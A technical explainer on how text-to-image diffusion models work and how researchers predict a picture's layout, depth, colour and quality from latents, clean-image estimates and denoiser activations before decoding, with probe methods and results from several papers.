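# Predicting What a Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Will Draw from Its Latents and Activations

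## How a diffusion model makes an image, and where its state can be read

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise a little at a time, usually over a few dozen steps, until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image are well-known examples. Most of these models remove the noise from an array of numbers called the latent, which is much smaller than the array of pixels. A separate network, the decoder, converts the latent into pixels at the end.

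For most of the run, the image exists only as an unfinished array and the numbers that the networks compute from it. Researchers have used those numbers to predict where the main object will stand, how near or far each part of the scene will look, whether something in the prompt will be missing, and how an automatic judge will score the result. Some want to save computing time. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts quality early so that a user can drop a bad image before it is finished. Others want to know what the model has learned. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) tests whether a model trained only on flat images, with no depth information, forms an internal representation of a three-dimensional scene.

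### From prompt to picture

Suppose we give the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall" to Stable Diffusion v1, the open model that Chen and colleagues studied. The model's design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

The text encoder runs once, at the start, and converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or part of a word). The denoiser receives these same vectors at every step. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

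Next, a random number generator fills a 64×64×4 array with noise drawn from a normal distribution. This array is the first latent. The user or the software picks the seed, a number that determines those draws. The same prompt with a different seed produces a different bicycle against a different wall.

The denoiser then runs in a loop. At each step, it takes in the current latent, the step number and the text vectors, and outputs an estimate of the noise in the latent, as an array of the same shape. A sampler (a few lines of arithmetic, with no learned weights) uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner latent, which goes back into the denoiser. Chen and colleagues ran 15 such steps per image, and Cui and colleagues ran 25. Most of the computation happens in this loop. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the denoiser in Stable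 Diffusion has about 860 million parameters against 123 million in the text encoder, and the denoiser runs at every step.

When the loop ends, the decoder, one half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), turns the finished latent into a 512×512 picture in a single pass.

A 512×512 colour image has 512×512×3 = 786,432 values, while its latent has 64×64×4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Each position in the latent holds four numbers and corresponds to a patch of 8×8 pixels, which has 192 values. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder first, separately from the diffusion model, to discard fine detail that people barely notice and keep the rest. They also kept the two-dimensional arrangement, so the top left of the latent becomes the top left of the picture, which makes it easier to read the layout from the latent. Nearly all large image and video generators now work in a latent space,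 according to *Generative Models* (2026).

### The noising formula and the clean-image estimate

To train the denoiser, engineers run the process in the other direction. They take a real image, encode it into a clean latent $x_0$, and mix in noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an array of normally distributed noise, $t$ is the noise level, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a constant that engineers fix in advance, close to 1 at low noise levels and close to 0 at the highest. The denoiser receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs $\varepsilon_\theta$, an estimate of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between $\varepsilon_\theta$ and $\varepsilon$. This method comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel's *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which applied it to pixels. Rombach and colleagues later applied it to latents.

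Ho and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels. On their schedule, the image's coefficient $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.28 halfway up the noise levels, where the noise's coefficient is 0.96, and about 0.006 at the highest level. So a latent is mostly noise for a large part of the run.

Anyone who has an estimate of the noise can rearrange the formula to get an estimate of the clean latent:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

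This is the clean-image estimate. It is what the finished latent would be if the denoiser's current noise estimate were exactly right, and it costs almost nothing extra, since the denoiser has to output $\varepsilon_\theta$ at every step anyway. It is also fragile early on. Subtract the true $x_0$ and the remaining error is the error in the noise estimate times $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$. On the schedule above, that multiplier is about 3.4 at the midpoint and about 157 at the first step. (Early estimates look blurred, because the denoiser's output is close to an average over the many pictures still possible.)

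The sampler therefore moves only part of the way toward $\hat{x}_0$. In the method of Ho and colleagues, it removes a fraction of the estimated noise, adds a little fresh noise, and runs the denoiser again.

Newer models vary this scheme. In classifier-free guidance (Ho and Salimans, 2022, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*), the sampler gets two noise estimates per step, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them as $(1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\text{prompt}) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$. A larger $w$ makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Flow matching (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*) trains the network to output a velocity $v$, the direction and speed at which the latent should move between noise and data. Stable Diffusion 3 (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution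 Image Synthesis*) uses a straight-line version, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$, in which the clean-image estimate is $x_t - t\,v$.

The denoiser can be a U-Net or a transformer. A U-Net, used in Stable Diffusion v1 and SDXL, is a mostly convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) showed that a transformer can replace the U-Net. The transformer, used in Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image, cuts the latent into small patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

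### Two meanings of "before decoding"

Predicting a picture "before decoding" can mean two quite different jobs.

In the easier case, sampling is over and only the decoder has yet to run. The 16,384 numbers in the finished latent already determine the picture, so the question is how simple a predictor can be and still recover a given property from them. Predicting at this point saves only one decoder pass, after dozens of denoiser calls.

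The harder job is to predict the image while sampling is still under way. Suppose someone stops at step 5 of 25 and wants to know whether the bicycle will be there at all. Four fifths of the denoiser calls remain, so an early answer would be useful but is hard to get. The latent is still mostly noise, and a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step can still change the outcome. If the sampler adds none, the current latent and the prompt determine the picture, but only through all the remaining calls, and a predictor has to estimate the result without running them. Most of the research concerns predictions made during sampling.

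Ho and colleagues found an early sign that a partly noisy image could be used to predict the final one. In the clean-image estimates made during sampling, large-scale features appeared first and details last. They also froze a partly noisy image of a face and completed it several times with different random noise. The resulting faces shared high-level attributes. When they froze the image at a high noise level, only large-scale features carried over, and at a low level everything did except fine detail. A partly noisy state therefore constrains the result, and does so more as the noise decreases. These were small pixel-space models without text prompts, and people judged the similarity by eye, so the experiment did not measure how predictable any one attribute is.

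### The places to read

The most obvious place to read the model's state is the latent $x_t$, the array passed from one denoiser call to the next. Apart from a few past noise estimates that some samplers keep, it is the only changing data carried between steps. Whatever the denoiser computes about the bicycle at step 5 can affect step 6 only through those 64×64×4 numbers.

The clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$ is the latent with the estimated noise removed, and it has the same shape as the latent. The decoder can turn it into a picture at any step, so a person can look at it or an ordinary image classifier can take it as input.

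Activations are the numbers inside the denoiser at a given layer and step. Chen and colleagues read them from the 16 self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1, where each position in the image draws on all the others. An activation there is a grid like the latent, often coarser, but with many more values at each position than the latent's four. The denoiser computes all activations from the latent, the step number and the text vectors, so an activation cannot contain anything about the picture that those inputs lack. But it can hold the same information in a form that is much easier to extract. People working on U-Nets call the shrinking half the "encoder side" and the enlarging half the "decoder side". Both are separate from the VAE decoder, which makes the pixels.

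Activations are hard to interpret one number at a time, so some researchers first use a network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite them as a sum of a few learned features.

Cross-attention maps show how the prompt enters the picture. In a U-Net, certain layers let every image position draw on the text vectors. Rombach and colleagues compute this as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

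where the queries $Q$ come from the image activations, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors, and $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax part is a table with one row per image position and one column per token. Take the column for "bicycle", fold it back into a grid, and the result is a map of how strongly each region draws on that word. Every row sums to 1, so the words compete for each region. There is one such table for every cross-attention layer at every step (and usually several, since a layer runs a number of attention operations in parallel).

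Many transformer denoisers have no separate cross-attention layer. Esser and colleagues put text and image tokens into one sequence, where every token can attend to every other. Cui and colleagues, who work with FLUX and Qwen-Image as well as SDXL, still get maps from such models, because the attention from image positions to words is a block of the full attention matrix. Unlike in cross-attention, the rows of that block don't sum to 1, because image positions also attend to each other. Maps from FLUX and SDXL are therefore similar, but their raw values don't mean quite the same thing.

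The last signal a predictor can read is the text encoding, the vectors that the text encoder produces before sampling begins. It is the same for every seed, so a predictor that sees only the text encoding can learn that some prompts tend to go wrong, such as those asking for crowds of similar objects, but it can't predict that seed 7 will omit a bicycle and seed 8 will include it. This predictor serves as the prompt-only baseline, which a predictor that reads the generator's state should beat.

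### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a small model that takes one of these arrays and predicts a property of the finished image. Training the probe does not change the generator. Researchers generate a batch of images, store the internal state at the steps they care about, and label the finished images. Then they fit the probe to predict the labels from the stored state and test it on images that were not used for fitting.

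Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each, using a different prompt and different noise for every picture. Two other models labeled the pictures automatically. TRACER marked the most prominent object in each finished picture, and MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel. The team removed explicit and violent images, visibly corrupted ones (about a tenth of the set), pictures with little or no depth, such as black-and-white comic art, and pictures in which TRACER found no object. Of the 617 that remained, they used 246 for training and 371 for testing.

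They fitted a separate linear probe for each of the 16 layers at each of the 15 steps, or 240 per property. At each position in the grid, a probe takes a weighted sum of the activation values, and simple interpolation then enlarges the resulting map to 512×512. Each depth probe has one weight per channel, and each object mask probe has two. A probe this small cannot do much image recognition by itself, so if it succeeds, the activation must already contain the information in a fairly simple form.

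Cui and colleagues used a bigger probe and a different label. Their probe is a small convolutional network that takes cross-attention maps and predicts the finished image's ImageReward score. ImageReward is a model trained on human comparisons to score how well a picture suits its prompt. They trained the probe on 15,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with descriptions, and tested it on 5,000 captions it had not seen. Low-scoring images were rare, so they used those more often in training. A convolutional probe can combine evidence from across a whole map, which should help accuracy. But it can also compute more of the prediction itself, so its success is weaker evidence about how the generator organises its information.

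In both projects the labels come from other neural networks, so a perfect depth probe would reproduce MiDaS's output, including its mistakes, and a perfect quality probe would reproduce ImageReward's scores, even where people would disagree with them. A probe might also fit a chance pattern among a very large number of activation values. Chen and colleagues checked for this by fitting the same kind of probe to a denoiser with random weights, where its accuracy cannot come from anything the real denoiser learned in training.

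### Measures of success

Four measures cover most of the results:

- The Dice coefficient compares two regions: twice the area of their overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not touch.
- Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and label. Zero is perfect, and the size of any other value depends on the units of the label.
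- Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same order).
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect.

Spearman correlation and AUC both depend heavily on which images are in the test set. Cui and colleagues label an image good if its score is above the median and bad if it is below. They chose test images with a wide range of scores, which keeps any one score range from dominating. It also makes the images easier to rank than those a user would get from ten seeds of one prompt, where the scores may be close together.

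### Counting time

Researchers in this field number time in opposite directions. Ho and colleagues count $t$ down from 1,000, which is pure noise. Chen and colleagues count steps up from 1 to 15, and Cui and colleagues from 1 to 25. Flow-matching papers use a scale from 0 to 1, but its direction varies. Lipman and colleagues put noise at 0 and data at 1, while Esser and colleagues do the reverse, so $t = 0.1$ is nearly pure noise in Lipman's paper and a nearly finished picture in Esser's.

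Sampling progress is the share of denoising steps completed, from 0% for pure noise to 100% for the finished latent. It puts different step counts and timesteps on one scale. Step 5 of 15 is 33%, step 5 of 25 is 20%, and $t = 800$ on a 1,000-step countdown is also 20%. An activation is computed during a step but counts as if that step were complete, so a reading from the first of 15 denoiser calls is at 7%, even though the input latent was pure noise.

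The scale measures the percentage of denoising steps completed, and different models can have different amounts of noise at the same percentage. The noise coefficient is 0.96 halfway through the schedule of Ho and colleagues, but 0.5 halfway along the straight-line path of Esser and colleagues with evenly spaced steps. Comparisons between models at the same percentage are therefore rough. The percentage is more reliable within one model. Cui and colleagues ran their probe at step 2 of 10, step 5 of 25 and step 10 of 50, each 20% of the way through, and the Spearman correlation varied by no more than 0.02 for prompts of similar complexity.

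## Reading the latent without the decoder

A finished Stable Diffusion latent holds four numbers at each position. A few multiplications turn these numbers into a recognisable picture, even though their meanings emerged while the autoencoder trained and nobody assigned them.

### A thumbnail from twelve numbers

The trick came from someone who wanted a progress display. In *Decoding latents to RGB without upscaling*, a thread on the forum of Hugging Face (a company that hosts open AI models), a developer wanted to show the picture at every step, but the VAE decoder was too slow to run that often. The developer compared some latents with their decoded pictures and found that a weighted sum of the four channels gave a usable approximation of the colour. For Stable Diffusion v1.4 the weights are

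$$\begin{pmatrix} R\\ G\\ B\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.298 & 0.187 & -0.158 & -0.184\\ 0.207 & 0.286 & 0.189 & -0.271\\ 0.208 & 0.173 & 0.264 & -0.473\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} c_1\\ c_2\\ c_3\\ c_4\end{pmatrix}$$

where $c_1$ to $c_4$ are the latent's values at one position. The same twelve weights apply at all 64×64 positions, so a whole preview takes 49,152 multiplications. The developer put the speed at over two thousand times that of the decoder. The result is a 64×64 thumbnail, with one pixel where the decoder would produce a block of 8×8.

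The columns show roughly what each channel does. Raising $c_1$ raises red, green and blue by similar amounts, so the spot gets brighter. Raising $c_2$ also brightens the spot but gives it a green tint. Raising $c_3$ removes red and adds green and blue, shifting the colour toward cyan. Raising $c_4$ reduces all three colours, blue the most, so lowering it makes the spot bluer.

The developer fitted the weights to some grey images, some strongly coloured ones and some mid-tones, and judged the result by eye. The colours look slightly washed out, and are worse for some images than for others. The result is good enough to give a rough idea of the composition, which was the aim.

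The weights belong to one autoencoder. SDXL has a different one, and Vass (2024), in *Explaining the SDXL latent space*, gives these weights for it, on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255:

$$\begin{aligned} R &= 60c_1 - 60c_2 + 25c_3 - 70c_4 + 150\\ G &= 60c_1 - 5c_2 + 15c_3 - 50c_4 + 140\\ B &= 60c_1 + 10c_2 - 5c_3 - 35c_4 + 130\end{aligned}$$

In SDXL latents, the second channel shifts colour between red and cyan, whereas in v1.4 it mostly sets brightness. Applying the v1.4 weights to an SDXL latent would therefore give the wrong colours.

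A linear preview treats each latent position separately and can't show detail smaller than one position. Small decoders avoid both limits. A later post in the forum thread describes one, built only from convolutional layers, that turns the same latent into a full 512×512 picture. It is slower than the matrix, but its developer expected it to be far faster than the official decoder. The best-known decoder of this kind is TAESD (Tiny AutoEncoder for Stable Diffusion). Some image-generation programs include both a preview matrix and a TAESD decoder for each family of models.

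### What the channels carry

Vass labels the four SDXL channels luminance, cyan/red, lime/purple, and pattern or structure. These labels are Vass's interpretation, and the last one is incomplete. By Vass's own weights, a one-unit rise in the "pattern" channel lowers red by 70, green by 50 and blue by 35, so it darkens the picture nearly as much as a one-unit drop in luminance.

Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test on the Stable Diffusion autoencoder in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*. They encoded 300 single-colour images and averaged each latent over its positions, leaving four numbers per image. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The first three directions covered 54.6%, 31.7% and 13.5% of the variance, and the fourth almost none. The first depends mainly on channels 1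 and 2 and roughly follows brightness (its correlation with the image's mean intensity was 0.72). The second and third run from green to magenta and from blue to orange, and both mix channels 3 and 4. These results agree fairly well with the forum developer's matrix, which came from different images and a different method.

To find out which latent channels store shape, Arias and colleagues encoded 80 grey images of simple patterns, set some channels to zero, decoded the result, and measured its structural similarity to the original. On a scale from 0% for the all-zero latent to 100% for the full latent, channel 1 alone recovered 72%, channel 4 alone 56%, and channels 2 and 3 under 5% each. So channel 4 carries shape as well as colour. The percentages are less precise than they look, because the whole scale covers only the narrow gap between a similarity of 0.35 for the all-zero latent and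 0.49 for the full latent. Zeroing a channel also gives the decoder an input unlike anything in its training.

In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied natural images rather than flat colours and grey patterns. They used the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and FLUX.2, which have between 4 and 32 channels. They added a constant to one channel at every position and decoded the result. A small constant changed only the picture's colour, while a larger one also began to alter edges and textures. They generally found no one-to-one match between channels and colours. A single channel usually controls a mixture of colours, and two different channels may both turn the picture green.

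They still found a simple structure in directions that combine channels. Every autoencoder had one direction for brightness and two for pairs of opposing colours. When they trained their own autoencoders with only three channels, each channel lined up with one of these directions. Their explanation is that colour in natural images varies along roughly these axes, so a network that compresses such images ends up using them.

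Pach, Bader and colleagues found much the same in FLUX.1 (*The Latent Color Subspace*, 2026). When they encoded 400 solid colours, three directions accounted for all the variance. One runs from light to dark. In the plane of the other two, the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the saturation. Solid colours can vary in only three ways, so at least three directions had to appear. Three were enough, which means that the colours lie in a flat space that can be read with a linear formula. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image showed a similar arrangement.

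Colour is easy to read from a finished latent using a weighted sum of its channels, but recognising an object such as a bicycle takes a more complex calculation. Naming each channel gives at best a rough guide to what it encodes.

### Latent-CLIP

In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) classify finished latents without first decoding them into pictures. An ordinary CLIP model turns a picture into a vector that can be compared with the vectors of captions. Latent-CLIP produces the same kind of vector from a 64×64×4 latent. A latent can then be classified by computing vectors for captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picking the one closest to the latent's vector.

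Becker and colleagues trained two versions on 2.7 billion pairs of latents and captions. They made these latents by encoding existing images, so they also tested the models on latents from a generator. They made a second copy of ImageNet, a standard test set with 1,000 classes, by encoding each image, adding noise, and letting SDXL-Turbo (a fast version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps) remove the noise. The table gives the share of images for which the top answer was correct, with the closest ordinary CLIP models for comparison.

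| Model | Reads | Real ImageNet | Generated ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-CLIP, 8×8 patches | latent | 68.8% | 81.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION data | pixels | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, DataComp data | pixels | 72.8% | 84.5% |
| Latent-CLIP, 4×4 patches | latent | 73.5% | 84.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION data | pixels | 70.2% | 83.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp data | pixels | 73.5% | 85.1% |

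Training data matters about as much as whether a model reads latents or pixels. On real images the comparison slightly favours Latent-CLIP, because its latents came from 512×512 images while the pixel models used images of about 224×224 or 256×256. Still, a latent 48 times smaller than its picture keeps enough information to tell a thousand kinds of object apart.

The time saved depends on how often the decoder would otherwise run. Becker and colleagues measured the saving in a method that adjusts the initial noise over 50 rounds to raise an image's score. Each round needs one denoiser call and one score, so an ordinary CLIP scorer needs the decoder 50 times. Latent-CLIP cut the total time by 21%, from 11.59 to 9.11 seconds. The saving would be much smaller in an ordinary run, which decodes only once. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the right objects, counts, colours and positions,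 the average score was 0.54 without adjustment. It rose to 0.60 and 0.62 with the two latent scorers, and to between 0.59 and 0.61 with pixel scorers of similar size.

The team also fine-tuned Latent-CLIP on more than 500,000 human choices between images. This produced a reward model that scores latents by how much people would like the picture. It performed about as well as reward models that work on pixels. In a separate test, they used Latent-CLIP to steer generation away from harmful content without decoding the intermediate images. On a set of risky prompts, the share of inappropriate results fell from 32% to 16% with Latent-CLIP and to 19% with a pixel model.

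Training takes a lot of compute. The larger version took just over four days on 256 A100 processors, or about 25,000 processor-hours, and the whole training must be repeated for a new autoencoder such as FLUX's. Becker and colleagues also tried adapting existing CLIP models to latents, but the adapted models did worse.

Latent-CLIP was also trained only on latents without added noise, so it hasn't learned to score latents from the middle of a run. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) note in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the usual metrics, such as CLIPScore and ImageReward, need the finished image and can't take a noisy latent. A scorer for noisy latents would have to train at many noise levels and take the noise level as an input, as the denoiser does.

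### The clean-image estimate as an average

Without such a scorer, the natural way to look at an unfinished latent is through the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$. This estimate starts out blurred because of what the denoiser learns to do.

Take one noisy latent $x_t$. Many different clean latents could have turned into it, each with its own noise, and the denoiser has to give a single answer for all of them. Ho and colleagues penalise the squared error of that answer. Suppose the answer is $g$, and let $m$ be the average of the clean latents that fit $x_t$ and the prompt, with likelier ones counting for more. Then the expected squared error is

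$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_0 - g\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_0 - m\rVert^2 + \lVert g - m\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $g$, and the second is zero when $g = m$. The average is therefore the best possible answer. It makes no difference that the denoiser predicts the noise instead of the clean latent, because once $x_t$ is known, the noising formula converts one into the other. So for a well-trained denoiser

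$$\hat{x}_0 \approx \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t, \text{prompt}].$$

With the prompt about the red bicycle, an early latent is consistent with pictures that have the bicycle in many positions. An ideal denoiser would return their average, a reddish smear on a brick-coloured background. As the noise decreases, fewer pictures fit and the smear sharpens into a frame and two wheels. At the first step the latent is almost pure noise, so the denoiser would return almost the same average for every seed.

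Classifier-free guidance complicates this. The formula for $\hat{x}_0$ is linear in the noise estimate, so guidance gives $(1+w)$ times the average with the prompt minus $w$ times the average without it. The result exaggerates what the prompt adds and is no longer an average. The decoder adds another distortion. It learned from the latents of sharp images, and its output for a blurred latent need not be the average of the possible pictures. The preview matrix is safer here because it only takes weighted sums, so its preview of an average latent is exactly the average of the individual previews.

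Overall colour and brightness become readable first because averaging over many positions reduces the noise but preserves what those positions share. Halfway up the noise levels of Ho and colleagues, the image's coefficient is 0.28 and the noise's is 0.96. If one channel of the clean latent has the value 1 throughout a patch of brick wall, the noise at any single position is more than three times as strong as the image. Averaging over 16×16 positions, an area of 128×128 pixels, leaves the image part at 0.28 but shrinks independent noise by the square root of 256, from 0.96 to 0.06. The patch's average colour is then nearly five times as strong as the remaining noise. The joints between the bricks change from one position to the next, so the same averaging removes them, and the denoiser can't recover them until the noise is much lower.

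Ho and colleagues saw the same order by eye. They also measured how much of an image's information describes detail that nobody would notice. Their best model for 32×32 pictures needed about 3.75 bits per value to reproduce a picture exactly. More than half of that, 1.97 bits, described differences too small to see, with a typical size of 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Santamaria and colleagues' method, ColorTuning, uses the early colour to give an object an exact final colour. For "a car of color #7B3F00", it first changes the prompt to "a brown car". Partway through the run, it decodes $\hat{x}_0$, finds the car with a segmentation model, and measures the car's average colour. A small network then calculates how far to move the latent along the colour directions, and the method applies that shift over the remaining steps. On a benchmark with finely graded colours, FLUX's accuracy rose from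 5.86% to 81.20%. This is indirect evidence that the early colour is close to the final one, because a correction based on a badly wrong measurement would usually miss.

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, compute the same estimate and call it "final image extrapolation". They extrapolate the sampler's current direction over all the remaining steps, which gives the same formula for $\hat{x}_0$. For one prompt, they generated about 5,000 samples with different seeds, ran CLIP on the estimates from every step, and looked for the main ways the pictures varied. They then trained small add-ons to the model that act as sliders for those variations. They describe the estimate as the image the model is planning, which is too strong for an ordinary diffusion model at an early step, when the estimate is a blend of many images. The description fits their main experiments better, because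 those used a version of SDXL that finishes in four steps, so each step has to get much closer to a complete picture.

### What a decoded early latent fails to show

Even when the current latent and the prompt determine a single final picture, the clean-image estimate is an average over every clean latent consistent with them. Two runs may therefore have similar blurry estimates at step 5 and end in quite different pictures. The difference is already present in their latents, but a person looking at the decoded estimates is unlikely to see it.

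Guo and colleagues compared an off-the-shelf model with probes they trained on the denoiser's activations. They stopped sampling 20% of the way through, decoded $\hat{x}_0$, and scored the result with BLIP-ITM, a model that judges whether a picture matches a text. The Spearman correlation with BLIP-ITM's score for the finished image was about 0.52. The probes, using activations from the same point, typically reached correlations above 0.9.

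Activations contain no information that is missing from the denoiser's inputs, so whatever those probes used was already available at 20%. The decoded estimate either loses some of that information or presents it in a form that BLIP-ITM can't use. The comparison doesn't show which, because the probes were given a different signal and were also trained on unfinished images, while BLIP-ITM was trained on finished ones. Training a probe on the decoded estimates, with the same labels, would distinguish the two explanations.

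## Predicting depth and foreground from the denoiser's activations

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for scene geometry. They asked whether Stable Diffusion v1.4, which was trained without depth data, represents how near or far things are, and whether it does so before a viewer can make out the picture. They fitted probes to the activations, then edited the activations to see whether the object in the finished picture would move.

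### Two linear probes

The team looked for depth in two forms. Many Stable Diffusion pictures show a sharp subject in front of a blurred background, so one probe sorts pixels into foreground and background. Other pictures, such as a hotel room, recede gradually, so a second probe gives every pixel a depth. TRACER supplied the foreground labels and MiDaS the depth labels. (MiDaS gives the inverse of distance, so near regions have high values.)

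The data were the 617 pictures described earlier. Their prompts came from LAION-Aesthetics v2, which the developers of Stable Diffusion had also used for fine-tuning, so the model had been trained on similar prompts.

Call the output of one self-attention layer at one step $A$. It is a grid of $h\times w$ positions with $c$ numbers at each. The depth probe is

$$\hat d = \text{Interp}(A\,w), \qquad w\in\mathbb{R}^{c}$$

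where Interp enlarges the small grid to 512×512. The foreground probe computes two scores per pixel, one for each class:

$$\hat m = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Interp}(A\,W)\big), \qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{c\times 2}$$

A pixel counts as foreground if its foreground score is higher than its background score. Chen and colleagues fitted $w$ with the Huber loss, which behaves like squared error for small errors but grows more slowly for large ones. They fitted $W$ with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

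The layers range from 64×64 positions with 320 numbers each to 8×8 positions with 1,280 each, so a depth probe has at most 1,280 weights. In the foreground probe, only the difference between the two columns of $W$ determines which score is higher. Each probe therefore uses a single direction in activation space. The depth probe measures how far an activation lies along its direction, while the foreground probe uses only which side of zero the activation is on.

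The probe applies the same weights at every position and can't compare a position with its neighbours. If the depth of a patch of wall depends on the rest of the room, the denoiser must already have put that context into the patch's activations for the probe to predict that depth.

### Accuracy a third of the way through

The denoiser results below come from probing self-attention layers in the upsampling half of the U-Net. For comparison, the team also probed a self-attention layer in the VAE and a denoiser with random weights.

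| Activations from | Foreground Dice at 33% | Foreground Dice at 100% | Depth error at 33% | Depth error at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| VAE layer | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

One figure caption gives the final depth error as 0.50 instead of 0.47. Accuracy rose steeply over the first five denoising steps and hardly changed afterwards. In one example, the foreground probe outlined the object at the second step, 13% of the way through.

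A network with random weights shows how much a linear probe can extract from the architecture alone. Its best depth error was 0.95, about twice the trained denoiser's, and chance patterns can't explain a gap that large.

*Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) applies a cruder control to Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing the activations with random vectors of the same length. After 30 training steps, linear probes on the real activations reached a mean intersection over union of 0.36 to 0.65 (the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes). Probes on the random vectors stayed near 0.08. The probes were trained and tested on the same sample, so the result shows how easily the classes separate but is only weak evidence about how the probes would do on new pictures.

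For the foreground, however, a random network is a weak baseline. When Chen and colleagues later shifted each test mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the shifted masks still overlapped the originals with a median Dice of 0.46. The objects are evidently large, and a fixed blob in the middle of every frame would probably beat 0.30. The prompt also carries some information about where the foreground is, because a portrait nearly always has a head and shoulders near the centre. Scores for an average mask and for a prompt-only baseline would show how much of the 0.84 depends on the particular picture.

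Prediction accuracy varied across the network. At the last step, depth errors on the 16×16 grids ranged from 0.474 to 0.522 in the enlarging half and from 0.519 to 0.559 in the shrinking half, and the error at the 8×8 bottleneck between them was 0.594. Convolutional layers generally did worse than self-attention layers, and improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8×8. Chen and colleagues attribute this to depth prediction needing information from the whole scene. Self-attention gives every position access to that information, while a 3×3 convolution comes close only on a very small grid.

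They also tried penalising abrupt changes in the predicted depth, as designers of depth estimators often do, but this made the probes worse. Each position on a 16×16 grid covers 32×32 pixels of the picture, and real scenes do change abruptly over that distance.

The VAE was trained on clean latents, so its Dice of 0.15 at 33% may only mean that noise disrupts its activations. It also receives neither the prompt nor the step number. The comparison at 100% is more informative because the latent is then nearly clean, like the inputs the VAE learned to decode. A linear probe on the VAE's self-attention layer then predicts the foreground fairly well (Dice 0.71) but still predicts depth poorly (error 0.84), while the denoiser's activations give a depth error of 0.47. So the denoiser seems to compute information about depth that isn't linearly available in that layer of the VAE, which only has to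 reproduce the pixels.

### TRACER and MiDaS on unfinished pictures

Chen and colleagues also decoded the unfinished latent at each step and ran TRACER and MiDaS on the resulting pictures. TRACER couldn't find the object in the early pictures. For a picture of a hotel room, the depth probe recovered the layout by step 5 of 15 (33%), while MiDaS failed until step 11 (73%). *From Pixels to Pictures*, a project that builds on this work, reports a similar delay. Its probes found depth, foreground and shading from step 3 of 15 (20%), but VGG-16, an ordinary image classifier, named the object correctly only from about step 12 (80%).

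The early pictures may already contain the information. TRACER, MiDaS and VGG-16 learned from ordinary images, and a decoded latent full of noise is unlike their training data. Each probe, however, learned from activations at the same step where the team tested it. The denoiser also had the prompt and the noise level, and it was trained to find images in noisy latents.

The denoiser computes its activations from the latent, the prompt and the step number, so any information the probe found at step 5 was already in those inputs. A large enough network trained on noisy latents and prompts could in principle match the probe, if only by repeating the denoiser's calculation. The comparison does show that the denoiser has extracted information about depth and foreground by step 5, and that a single weighted sum of its activations can recover it.

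A fair comparison would fine-tune a depth estimator such as MiDaS on decoded latents from every step, with the finished picture's depth map as the label, and give it the noise level and the prompt. The estimator and the probe would use the same training and test pictures. Because MiDaS is vastly larger than a linear probe, the comparison would report accuracy for networks of several sizes. The estimator should also be run on the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$, which is easier to read than the decoded noisy latent that Chen and colleagues used.

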